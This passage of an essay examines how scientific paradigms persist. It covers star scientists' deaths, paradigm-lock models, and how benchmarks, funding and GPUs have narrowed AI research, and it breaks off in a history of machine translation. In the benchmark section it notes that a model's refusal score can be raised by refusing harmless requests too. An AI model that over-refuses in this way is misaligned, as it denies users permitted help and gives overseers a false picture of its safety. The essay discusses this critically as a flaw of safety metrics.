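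The researchers then identified the small subfields in which each star had worked. They took papers the star had written in the last five years of life and used an algorithm from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to find others with similar titles, abstracts and subject keywords. The algorithm ignores citations and co-authorship, so a subfield could include people with no connection to the star.

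This produced 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. For comparison, the researchers built 31,142 subfields around papers by stars who were still alive. They matched these papers to the dead stars' papers by journal, year, number of authors, citations and the star's age. The two sets of subfields had followed similar trends until the deaths, so any later difference between them is probably due to the star's death.

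After a star died, papers by their former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while papers by other scientists rose by 8.6%. The co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so within five years the rise fully offset the fall. The increase was largest among influential papers. The number of papers by other scientists in the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter hardly changed.

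Most of the growth came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield, rather than from the star's established competitors. These outsiders worked on the subfield's mainstream questions but drew on more recent research, much of it from other areas. Their success is surprising given the pivot penalty, though they chose which field to enter and when.

#### What had kept the outsiders away

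The stars had apparently not used formal powers to exclude anyone. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that evaluate NIH grant applications, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the prospect of challenging such a prominent figure was enough to deter outsiders. In Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?*, the philosopher of science Kevin Zollman suggested that because scientists have more ideas than time, they may drop one that would take a lot of effort to get accepted.

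The table shows how the rise in papers by outsiders, people who had never written a paper with the star, varied across subfields. Each row splits the subfields at the median. All rows except the first cover only the more highly cited half of the stars.

| Characteristic of the star or subfield | Change in outsiders' papers, below the median | Change, above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | +4% | +13% |
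| Similarity of the subfield's papers to one another | +22% | +7% |
| Tendency of its scientists to write papers in closed groups | +14% | +7% |
| Number of the star's co-authors on NIH panels | +14% | −8% |
| Share of its NIH funding held by the star's co-authors | +19% | +9% |

After a star scientist died, outsiders entered the field less readily when its scientists shared a narrow set of ideas or worked in closed groups, or when the star's allies held influential positions. These are correlations, and several of the differences could be due to chance. But they all fit the same pattern, which suggests that a star's co-authors can keep outsiders out of a field after the star's death.

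#### Barriers to entry do not show that the stars were wrong

None of this shows that the stars were defending a worse paradigm. The researchers checked whether later papers cited the newcomers' work without citing the earlier work it built on, which would suggest that the new work had replaced the old. They found no sign of radical disruption. Azoulay told Undark, "We don't really know whether they are coming in and turning against the superstar." He thought the changes looked more like normal science than a change of paradigm.

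Science as a whole may not have gained either. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. In an article for ProMarket, Azoulay and Graff Zivin wrote that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". In their study, they are more cautious and call the effect on social welfare ambiguous. Gatekeeping may help a young field build on shared methods, and the prospect of leading a field may encourage scientists to take risks.

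The study also only partly supports the hiring model. Akerlof and Michaillat cite an earlier version of it as possible evidence of homophily, but in their model biased evaluators reject candidates, and these stars rarely evaluated grants or edited journals. Outsiders seem to have been deterred earlier, when they decided what to study. Such deterrence could preserve a paradigm even if every hiring committee were fair, because the committees would never see the people who had stayed away.

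### Whether older scientists resist new theories

The deaths study does not establish that scientists rarely change their minds or that older ones are the most stubborn, though Planck's remark about opponents dying, which Kuhn quoted, implies both. The effect it found came mostly from stars who died relatively young, and was small and uncertain for older ones. The stars' prominence therefore seems to have mattered more than their age.

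Direct tests have mostly contradicted Planck. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond (1978) studied how British scientists responded to Darwin's theory of evolution after *On the Origin of Species* came out in 1859. The small minority who held out were on average about ten years older than those who accepted the theory, but age was only a minor factor overall. A later study, which Hektoen International describes, followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence. Among geologists, older scientists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones.

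Planck's own theory also gained support without its opponents having to die first. According to Edge's *Science Advances By Funerals*, leading physicists soon took quantum theory seriously because it explained a surprising experimental result. In the model's terms, their field had high power.

Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya searched biomedical papers for newly introduced terms and found that early-career scientists were more likely to try newer ideas, as Diverse Education reported. This finding does not contradict the evidence on Darwin, because trying an idea is different from accepting a theory after others have made the case for it. It suggests that a field with few openings for young people will try fewer new ideas.

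### What happens if people can change paradigm

Akerlof and Michaillat's model allows no switching after the first few scientists adopt the new paradigm. They cite Kuhn to justify this, although Kuhn thought that most scientists could be won over. Many of Darwin's contemporaries did change their minds.

In the 2017 version, Akerlof and Michaillat relaxed the assumption by letting some students reject their adviser's paradigm. If μ is the rate at which each tenured scientist trains such students, the growth equation gains an extra term:

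μ[(1 − a)(1 − σ)² − bσ²]

They found that if switching is common enough, the better paradigm ends up with a majority from any starting point. If switching is rare and the field can hardly tell good work from bad, either paradigm can prevail, although the loser keeps a few followers.

In the worked example, the trap disappears if just 3% of every adviser's students switch to the other paradigm. The better paradigm then reaches a majority of more than 90% from any starting share. The switching rate is the same in both directions, but when the better paradigm has a tenth of the scientists, its rival trains nine times as many students, so many more people join the better paradigm than leave it. The result that a worse paradigm can survive indefinitely therefore depends heavily on almost nobody changing sides.

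The larger the pivot penalty, the fewer researchers change direction, and the closer a field comes to the model's assumption. The evidence from Darwin's time may make switching look easier than it is for researchers with a lot invested in their methods. A Victorian botanist could accept evolution and go on classifying plants in much the same way, but a researcher whose skills apply to one kind of AI system has to learn new skills to switch, and may believe in the alternative for years before working on it.

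### Who judges whom, and who trains more students

The model also assumes that one evaluator, drawn from the whole field, judges each candidate. Akerlof and Michaillat report that their main result still holds if a committee decides instead. The result depends more on where the evaluators come from. If each camp in the worked example judged only its own students, 79% of better-paradigm candidates would get tenure, compared with 78% of their rivals. The better paradigm would then grow from any starting share, though very slowly. A few departments or companies that hire for a minority approach could therefore keep it alive while the rest of the field remained biased against it, though this arrangement would also protect a bad idea from criticism.

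Another assumption is that both camps train students at the same rate. In their 2017 version, Akerlof and Michaillat showed that a worse paradigm can come to dominate even if every evaluator judges candidates purely on the quality of their research, as long as its followers train enough extra students. The ratio of the two training rates has to exceed (1 − α)/β, which in the example is 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, so the worse paradigm would need to train about 17% more students per senior scientist. More funding for students could give it that advantage.

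## How benchmarks, funding and hardware narrow AI research

Candidates for AI research jobs have usually spent years on work that others were willing to publish and fund. Work is easier to publish if it improves the score on a benchmark, a shared task with a fixed dataset for comparing methods. It is easier to fund if companies want it, and experiments are easier to run if they suit the chips already on sale. Each of these pressures could narrow the range of AI research.

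### Benchmarks

For about three decades, AI researchers had no agreed way to tell whose approach was working. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces how that changed, using archives, 45 interviews and an analysis of 90,000 papers. The US military research agency DARPA had long given researchers at a few universities large grants with few conditions. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, its program managers lacked the technical knowledge to judge the work, so they watched the people presenting it for signs of nervousness. Results fell far short of what researchers had promised, and in the late 1980s much of the funding ended.

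In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with only a small budget, proposed a speech recognition contest. Teams would write programs to transcribe recordings they had not heard. The team whose program got the most words right would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program from the company BBN narrowly beat a Carnegie Mellon University program that relied on hand-written rules. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won decisively.

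Any method could enter such a benchmark contest, and the most accurate one won. A team got no credit for making its program easy to explain or able to learn from little data. Early machine-learning papers often included a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed how much data a method needed to learn well. Tables that give only accuracy have largely replaced those graphs.

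Benchmarks did not narrow the field at first. Through the 1990s and 2000s, researchers worked on decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks, among other methods. Computers and datasets were small enough that all of these were reasonably accurate, so a researcher could choose one for its clear explanations or its well-understood mathematics. In 2013, papers on deep learning multiplied. Koch and Peterson counted papers on five approaches at 14 leading venues from 1993 to 2018 and found that output on the others stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. Perhaps people who already used the older methods carried on while newcomers chose deep learning, but the paper counts don't show whether individual researchers switched methods.

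Benchmarking was about 25 years old by then, so it cannot be the whole explanation. A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes how benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other. Large neural networks were unusually good at the one thing benchmarks measured. They were also so opaque that reviewers struggled to judge them by any other standard, which made the scores matter more.

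Koch and Peterson attribute what followed to career incentives. If a paper needs a record score to be important, the safest plan is to get one with as little work as possible, by slightly changing the current best system. A researcher with a new approach has to compete against systems that other people have spent years tuning. The new approach might be better and still lose many early comparisons, and a doctoral student may not have time to keep trying.

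#### Ideas that become useful later

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) extend this argument in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, a position paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML. They borrow the biological term exaptation, which describes a trait that evolved for one function and later became useful for another. For instance, jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became part of the middle ear. Research ideas can also find new uses, but only if somebody keeps working on them in the meantime. Lotfi and colleagues argue that a single standard of success imposes an "exaptation tax", because ideas that do badly by that standard may disappear before anyone finds their use.

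One of their examples is backpropagation, the algorithm researchers use to train neural networks. Its mathematical core appeared in 1970 in a Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors, which did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos applied such techniques to neural networks in 1974, while trying to forecast politics. Another example is attention, the central operation in the transformer, which came from work on machine translation, a field that kept its own venues and standards for decades. AlphaFold2 later adapted transformer architectures to predict protein structures. No benchmark written in 1970 or 1990 could have identified either idea as important.

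These examples are limited because they include only ideas that survived. Lotfi and colleagues admit that nobody can observe the ideas that were lost, and they compare the problem to conservation. Biologists cannot say which extinct species would have proved essential, yet most people accept the case for protecting biodiversity. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much protection is worth paying for.

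Some of their cases also suggest that benchmarks delay good ideas more often than they destroy them. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical methods dominated until faster computers, more data and better training methods were available. Statistical translation did better on the benchmarks, and it probably was the better method at the time. Calling this lock-in would require evidence that neural translation could have overtaken statistical methods earlier if more people had worked on it.

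#### Acting intelligently and acting safely

Lotfi and colleagues think benchmarks suited the old question of whether machines can exhibit intelligent behaviour, because researchers could measure what a system did without agreeing on what intelligence is. For example, they could check whether a system correctly identified a bird in a photograph or won a game of Go, which has fixed rules.

Researchers increasingly ask whether machines can behave intelligently while remaining aligned, interpretable, safe and governable. People have to decide what counts as success in meeting these goals, and they disagree. For example, several definitions of alignment conflict, and researchers have shown that some reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. Over decades, researchers found that better scores on ability tests usually accompanied real progress. Lotfi and colleagues argue that nobody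 has yet shown this for safety scores.

A company can, for example, raise its model's refusal rate on harmful requests by making it refuse more requests of every kind. No dataset can settle how many harmless requests the model should be allowed to turn down. If safety researchers build their careers on improving such a score, they may become attached to it before anyone knows whether it measures safety. Philosophers or political scientists might be best placed to question it, but they have little chance of publishing at a conference that expects better benchmark results.

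The position paper draws this distinction too sharply. Some safety questions have definite answers, such as whether a model can write a working cyberattack or whether a monitor noticed sabotage that testers had planted, and benchmarks could work well for these. Tests of ability can also be vague about what they measure. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examines the benchmarks that companies highlight when they release models. Many of the creators say their benchmarks measure general knowledge or reasoning, but these mostly test science and mathematics. The paper concludes that the highlighted benchmarks serve market positioning more than scientific evaluation.

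Lotfi and colleagues want researchers to keep measurement but use other standards alongside benchmarks. They argue that if they are wrong about this, the only harm will be "some inefficiency". That harm may be more serious than it sounds for safety research, because if dangerous systems arrive soon, researchers could have spent the time testing them instead of on exploratory work that led nowhere.

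#### Who writes the tests

A field with many benchmarks could still be narrow if a few institutions write the most influential ones. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) compares the makers of language models with the makers of benchmarks. More than 150 organisations had released models by the end of 2024. Influence over benchmarks was much more concentrated, with three countries producing 83% of them.

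To measure that influence, they gave each benchmark a weight:

a = log(1 + c) + 0.25 log(1 + s)

In this formula, c is the number of academic citations a benchmark has and s is the number of users who have starred its code on the website GitHub. Each benchmark's weight was then divided among the institutions behind it. The resulting scores had a Gini coefficient of 0.89, where 0 means that every institution has the same influence and a value close to 1 means that one institution has nearly all of it. The figure is approximate, because the benchmark authors' affiliations were inferred with a language model and the names were not standardised. A researcher interviewed by AIhub described a similar pattern for datasets, saying that about 12 of some 400 institutions had created the datasets that account for at least half of all use in machine learning.

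Cebrian and colleagues see benefits in this concentration. A few widely accepted tests make it possible to compare models from many organisations. In their computer simulation, a faster flow of new benchmarks spread influence more widely, but a sudden rush of them temporarily made coordination harder.

#### What benchmarks have achieved

The main argument for benchmarks is that they have worked. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* accepts many of the ethical objections but treats their success in driving progress as undeniable. ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, was inseparable from the rise of deep learning in the 2010s. Shared tests let a student show that a good idea works without first winning over a famous professor. Bias in hiring matters most when evaluators can hardly tell good work from bad, so a trustworthy benchmark could protect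 a better paradigm from its opponents, as the 1987 speech contest did.

Critics have also underestimated how long the dominant approach would keep improving. The AI researcher François Chollet told Koch and Peterson that scaling, or building ever-larger models, had been in "diminishing returns territory for years". He guessed that training runs costing billions of dollars might produce models 20% better. By mid-2026, according to Lotfi and colleagues, models had left little room for improvement on the leading benchmarks, although scaling was only part of the reason.

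### Funding and employers

In 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta alone spent at least $20 billion. Koch and Peterson think companies prefer scaling because its results are predictable. An Apple scientist told them that adding data and computing power guarantees at least some improvement, but that nobody can schedule an intellectual breakthrough.

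Individual researchers have a similar reason to join the majority. In a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and maintaining a second-best alternative. Everyone would benefit from having the alternative if the dominant technology ran into trouble, but the people who maintained it would receive only a small part of that benefit, so too few choose to maintain it.

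#### Measuring the diversity of a field

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested whether the field had narrowed. They selected the AI papers from 1.84 million preprints posted up to August 2020, used an algorithm to sort the words in the abstracts into more than 550 topics, and measured the diversity of topics in three ways.

Balance measures how evenly papers are spread across topics. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the topics' shares of the research, one version adds up their squares:

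C = Σ pᵢ²

A higher C means a more concentrated field. The Weitzman measure ignores the shares and asks how different the topics are. It arranges them in a tree, joining the most similar ones first, and adds up the distances at which the branches join. The Rao–Stirling measure combines shares with distances. For every pair of topics, it multiplies the two shares by the distance d between the topics, then adds the results:

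R = Σ pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ

The table applies the measures to three imaginary fields with four topics each.

| Field | Shares of research | Distance between any two topics | Concentration, C | Weitzman | Rao–Stirling, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even and varied | 25% each | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.19 |
| One dominant topic | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.5 | 0.52 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| Even but similar | 25% each | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.04 |

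The Weitzman measure gives the same result for a field with one dominant topic as for a field spread evenly across the same four topics, because all four topics still exist in both. It could therefore fail to show narrowing when nearly everyone has moved to one approach and only a handful of people still work on the others.

The diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017, by the balance and Rao–Stirling measures. It levelled off earlier by the Weitzman measure. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different way of identifying AI papers, a different algorithm for finding topics and equal numbers of papers from each year. They generally found the same rise and levelling off, with a decline in some versions. The evidence up to 2020 fits stagnation better than narrowing.

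These results seem to conflict with Koch and Peterson's, since topics became more diverse while deep learning was crowding out other methods. Both could be true, because researchers were applying one method to more subjects. A field that uses neural networks for translation, X-rays and traffic has diverse topics, but all its work might lose value if a better method replaced neural networks. Topic-based measures only partly capture diversity of method, which matters more for overfitting than diversity of topic.

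#### What companies study

Companies took part in about 10% of the AI research that Klinger and colleagues examined, ten times their share of other research. The researchers repeatedly drew equal samples of 1,000 papers with company involvement and 1,000 without. The company papers were less diverse by every measure.

A comparison of 188 organisations that adjusted for how much each published was less conclusive. Companies were narrower in fifteen of the eighteen estimates, but only five estimates are clearly different from zero. Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley appeared among the least diverse organisations, alongside Google and Microsoft, although estimates for individual institutions are rough. If these universities train an unusually large share of future professors, their narrowness could spread in the way Akerlof and Michaillat's model predicts.

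Companies worked more than universities on language, computer vision, online advertising and software for graphics chips, while universities worked more on health, law, ethics and methods outside deep learning, such as swarm optimisation, which imitates the collective behaviour of animals. Companies also did a disproportionately large share of the research on one safety problem, adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a neural network. The division was therefore not simply between profitable and socially useful work.

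Company papers were also cited more, receiving 26 citations on average compared with 14 for other papers. Klinger and colleagues' estimates still imply about twice as many citations for company papers after accounting for topic, year and number of institutions. This may be because companies steer the field, or because they hire strong researchers and give them better equipment. The study did not follow individuals, so it cannot show whether people changed topics after reading company papers or moving to company jobs.

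Access to computing power probably explains some of industry's influence. Koch and Peterson cite work by Nur Ahmed and colleagues (2023) showing that industry researchers consistently lead on benchmarks. Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed had earlier described a "compute divide" separating companies and their elite university partners from smaller institutions. About 60% of the company papers in Klinger and colleagues' data had a university co-author. A professor without a company partner may have to choose questions that don't require large models, or study models that companies have already built.

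All these data predate ChatGPT, and companies may have kept some of their research private even then. The later growth of commercial language models could have narrowed the field further or attracted enough new people to support more approaches. Repeating the measurements on newer papers would show which happened.

### Hardware

Klinger and colleagues also draw on Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), which argues that ideas in AI succeed partly because suitable hardware, software and data happen to exist. Many central ideas of deep learning date from the 1950s to the 1980s, but researchers could not apply them at scale until the 2010s. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that made this possible came from the video-game industry.

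GPUs suit neural networks because both involve large amounts of simple arithmetic that can happen at the same time. In a basic network layer, each output yᵢ is a weighted sum of the inputs:

yᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ

A neural network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications. None of the outputs depends on another, so a GPU can calculate many of them at once. A decision tree suits a GPU less well because the answer to one question determines which question comes next.

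In the late 2000s, Andrew Ng and his students showed that GPUs could greatly speed up the training of neural networks. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, had almost the same design as one from 1989. According to Koch and Peterson, the main advance was that it could train on GPUs, which let its creators increase the number of adjustable weights from about 10,000 to 60 million. Other kinds of model could not benefit as much from GPUs or larger datasets.

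The transformer probably owes some of its success to the same chips. Doubling the length of a text doubles the computation in the recurrent networks that came before the transformer, but quadruples the computation in the transformer's attention, which compares every word with every other word. However, a recurrent network has to process the words in order, whereas a transformer in training can make its comparisons simultaneously. On a computer that did one calculation at a time, the transformer would look much less attractive.

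Deep learning's success on GPUs attracted more investment. Companies collected more data and built more computing infrastructure for it, which made it harder for other approaches to catch up. Klinger and colleagues compare this to nuclear power, where early military demand established a reactor design less suited to civilian use.

Researchers may still have chosen well if Hooker's argument is right, because an approach that runs cheaply on available chips has a real advantage for anyone deciding what to build this year over one that would need a factory to make new ones. But this outcome doesn't prove that the losing approaches have less potential, since nobody has tried them on hardware designed for them. Safety researchers can use hardware to help anticipate what might come next. A new architecture that runs well on existing chips could spread within months, while one that needs different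 chips would give more warning.

### When other scientists use AI

Koch and Peterson suspected that AI's narrowness would spread to other sciences. A biologist who adopts a large neural network also adopts a method that is hard to explain and easiest to judge by a score, and may come to depend on models that only companies can afford to build. A study of 41 million papers by Hao, Evans and colleagues (2026) fits that prediction. As Lotfi and colleagues note, it found that scientists as a group pursued a narrower set of themes even as individuals produced more.

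Both results make sense if AI tools help most where data is already plentiful. Each scientist gains by moving towards a data-rich subject, but if thousands do so, subjects with little data lose attention. The pattern might also arise if scientists in popular, data-rich fields adopted the tools first. The study covers scientists who use AI, so it does not measure the narrowing of AI research itself. But AI researchers use these tools too, and models trained on past work may help most with methods that are already common.

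### Investors in other approaches

Investors are putting large sums into attempts to leave the current paradigm, so the field is not completely locked in. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. His start-up, AMI, works on world models, which learn to predict how a situation will develop, including how an action would change it. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that LeCun calls language models a dead end. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) put the company's funding at $1.03 billion.

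David Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that pursues superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, called this Europe's largest seed investment (a start-up's first major funding). By September, Silver had recruited four former DeepMind colleagues. Three had worked with him on AlphaStar, a 2019 system that could beat leading players of the video game StarCraft II.

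Smaller companies have raised money too. Odyssey ML, which develops models that simulate the physical world, raised €267 million in June 2026 (The Irish Times, *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world*, 2026). Its investors included Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD. Nvidia and AMD make GPUs, so they stand to gain if a new approach succeeds on the same kind of chip.

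These sums are large for start-ups, but AMI and Ineffable together have only about a tenth of what Google, Microsoft and Meta spent on AI research in 2022. New companies also do not necessarily pursue a new paradigm. Kahn calls a whole generation of young companies, including Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, "neolabs" because they are recent and ambitious, whatever their technical approach. Even the companies that reject language models may keep much of the current paradigm. AlphaStar was a neural network, and a successor could use the same training algorithm and chips without starting from text.

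The founders' careers don't show that an ordinary researcher can change direction without putting their career at risk. Silver made his name in reinforcement learning and hired people who had worked on it with him, so Ineffable lets them return to skills they already have. LeCun's reputation could attract a billion dollars. Louis Castricato's case comes closer to showing that an ordinary researcher can make the change. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) begins with him in his eighth year of studying language models, when he started to feel he was reaching a dead end.

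Lotfi and colleagues consider the objection that wealthy laboratories already explore unusual ideas, so the field needs no further help. They reply that these laboratories choose which ideas to explore, and that questions about safety may get too little attention because the benefits go to everyone. The new companies lend some support to that reply, because their investors can expect a large return if world models or reinforcement learning produce more capable AI, but have much less reason to pay for research on how to control such systems before anyone knows whether the systems will work.

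## How AI researchers responded when the paradigm changed before

AI has changed paradigm several times since the 1950s, so we can use its history to test how strongly career investments discourage researchers from switching approaches. Much of the field moved within about three years of a convincing result when neural networks returned, when machine translation changed in the 2010s, and when language researchers turned to large pretrained models. If career investments strongly discouraged switching, most researchers would have kept to the old approach for years after a rival had clearly beaten it. But somebody had usually tried the winning idea fifteen or more years earlier.

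### The decline of the first neural networks

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to sort images by adjusting the weights of its connections. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford and another at the research institute SRI worked on similar machines. Their rivals worked on symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols.

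The perceptron had a serious limitation. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and one output that switches on when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ.

With both weights at 1 and θ at 1.5, the output is on only when both inputs are on. But no choice of weights and θ will turn it on only when exactly one input is on. That would require w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. The output also has to be off when both inputs are off, so θ could not be negative. Then w₁ + w₂ > θ, so the output would also be on when both inputs were on.

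An extra "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. If h is 1 only when both inputs are on, the output can use the rule x₁ + x₂ − 2h > 0.5. According to Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), researchers knew this by 1961. But they lacked a reliable way to train hidden units. Widrow had a procedure that worked in small experiments but wasn't guaranteed to work, and Rosenblatt included the training of hidden units in a list of fifteen problems he published in 1962.

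Olazaran found that neural network research was already in crisis by the mid-1960s, and that two of the three main groups had left the field before Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* came out in 1969. Popular histories say the book ended the field. It proved strict limits for networks without trainable hidden units, but it offered little about more complex networks beyond an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron would prove sterile.

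Widrow's group applied its learning rule to antennas and telephone systems, where it worked well. The SRI group's funding ran out in 1966, and most of its members moved to robotics within symbolic AI. Of the three, only Rosenblatt stayed with neural networks. His main funder, the Office of Naval Research, made grants of around $40,000 or $50,000, while the military agency ARPA (later DARPA) could spend millions and had chosen symbolic AI. Rosenblatt was still planning a perceptron that could see, hear and speak when he died in a boating accident in 1971.

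These researchers do not seem to have been trapped by their earlier work. Widrow's group found a new use for its main skill, and the SRI group switched to the competing approach within a few years. Funding seems to have influenced them more than loyalty to a method did.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that symbolic AI's institutional success led people to believe that Minsky and Papert had discredited neural networks as a whole. That is plausible, since their proofs were not that general. But Olazaran's thesis starts from the sociological principle that technical superiority results from settling a scientific dispute, so superiority cannot explain how the dispute was settled. This rules out the simplest explanation, that perceptrons lost because they worked badly. One of his own interviewees, Marshall Yovits, gave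 some support to that explanation. Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's funding at the Office of Naval Research, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless in the 1960s because nobody had the technology to build it properly.

### The return of the 1980s

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train hidden units to do useful things. Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere, whose counts Olazaran reports, estimated that the number of neural network researchers grew from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. A meeting in 1985 had 60 participants, the next one, in 1986, had 160, and the first big conference, in 1987, had 1,500.

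Widrow had worked in signal processing for two decades when he went to the 1986 meeting. Nobody recognised him until a speaker mentioned his 1963 work and he raised his hand to introduce himself. Two years later he was president of the new international society for neural networks. Minsky remained a critic of neural networks. At a 1988 conference he joked that everybody seemed to think he was the devil, and then continued his criticism.

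The growth figures are weaker evidence that researchers changed their minds than they seem. If a field grows from 200 people to 1,200, at least 1,000 of them are new to it. In Rappa and Debackere's 1990 survey of 700 neural network researchers, 34% came from electrical engineering, 19% from the physical sciences and 18% from computer science. Newcomers could have shifted the balance toward neural networks even if symbolic AI kept nearly all its researchers.

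*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) maps the 100 most cited authors in 27,656 publications that mentioned artificial intelligence, linking authors cited in the same publications. The map splits into two tight clusters, which suggests two separate communities. This fits a history in which two groups took turns dominating the field better than one in which a single group changed its approach, though a citation map cannot show whether any particular person switched.

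Still, the newcomers had already invested in careers in other fields. An electrical engineer or physicist who took up neural networks in 1987 was leaving a familiar subject for one with few jobs and hardly any journals, and hundreds of them did so within two years. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that past investments keep most researchers from changing subjects.

The years before 1986 offer stronger evidence of lock-in. Werbos's work on backpropagation dated from 1974, but almost nobody used this solution to the field's best-known problem for the next twelve years. Faster computers made the 1986 demonstrations easier, but the delay was probably also due to how few people were looking for a training method.

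### How a minority survived until 2012

In the late 1980s, researchers were more excited about neural networks than the results justified. A DARPA study led by Widrow produced a proposal for an eight-year, $390 million programme. The agency approved $33 million for 28 months, partly to compare neural networks with conventional methods. DARPA's deputy director of research admitted that theory could not yet support the hope that large networks would do well on large problems.

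During the 1990s many machine-learning researchers turned to support vector machines. A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its training problem has a single best solution, which a program can find reliably, while training a neural network can end in many different solutions. On the small datasets of the time, support vector machines often did as well as neural networks or better. Choosing them was sensible, but it left fewer people to find out what neural networks could do with more data.

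The neural network researchers who carried on needed funding that did not depend on outperforming competing methods every year. Some senior researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) regretted that funders had not supported ideas that scored badly at first, and linked this to the decline of neural networks until 2011. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) was an exception. It had helped bring Hinton to Toronto in 1987, and in 2004 it began a programme on neural computation under his leadership. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio were among the members. The programme mainly gave a scattered group reasons to meet, modest research money and some assurance that serious people valued their work.

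CIFAR's support also helped the group to keep training students. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered the ImageNet contest with a deep neural network called AlexNet. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for about 15% of the test images, compared with 26% for the best rival. By the following year most entrants were using deep neural networks. Vision researchers who had spent years designing by hand ways to describe edges and textures found that a network could learn better descriptions. Their labelled images and their knowledge of how to run fair tests remained useful.

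Koch and Peterson argue that AlexNet's design, which dated from 1989, had mainly needed more data and computing power. If so, more researchers alone could not have produced the 2012 result in the 1990s. But people had to build ImageNet and write the software that made graphics chips useful for training, and a larger community might have done both sooner.

CIFAR's example shows that a small amount of long-term funding can be enough to keep a neglected approach alive. But nobody has compared it with similar programmes that backed ideas which never worked, so it is unclear how often such funding is enough.

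### Machine translation

Machine translation is a better test of whether established researchers adopt a new paradigm, because one community ran the same annual contests before, during and after the change. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) begins its history with an earlier shock, a 2005 talk by Franz Och of Google about a system trained on more than a trillion words, using over a thousand processor cores. A co-author who was in the audience remembers academics expecting funders to reject their pending grant applications, and PhD students despairing of their unfinished dissertations.

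Google's system used the same statistical approach as theirs. It looked up phrases in a large table of translations, and used counts of short word sequences to judge which combination read most naturally. Google simply had more data. Each doubling of the training text raised the score by about the same amount, which we can write as

score = a + b·log₂(n),

where n is the number of words and b is the gain from one doubling. A laboratory with a thousandth of Google's text was therefore about ten doublings behind. But the same formula slowed Google down, since every further step required twice as much text. Smaller groups shared software and pooled their work, and in 2013 an academic team with modest hardware convincingly won the contest for translation into English.

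So the researchers who had stayed with statistical translation were right to ignore the panic, although their approach had only a few years left. Bengio and colleagues had published a neural language model in 2003, and Holger Schwenk's team built one into a statistical translation system in 2006. Few others took up the idea until Jacob Devlin and colleagues returned to it in 2014, in a paper that won a best paper award at the field's main conference. Meanwhile, other researchers were reviving a design from 1997 that translates entirely with neural networks. One part turns the original sentence into numbers, and another writes the translation from them.

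Within two years neural systems swept the annual contests. Google Translate announced its switch to neural translation in 2016, and research on statistical translation quickly faded. Saphra and colleagues credit GPUs with making the change possible. Chip makers had turned to parallel designs because they could no longer keep speeding up a single processor without using too much power.

BLEU, the main automatic score in machine translation, counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with one by a human. Researchers had warned in 2005 that this could favour the established systems, which built translations from phrases. Despite this moderate bias, neural translation won once it was clearly better, although the contests also used human judges.

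#### Who switched, and what they kept

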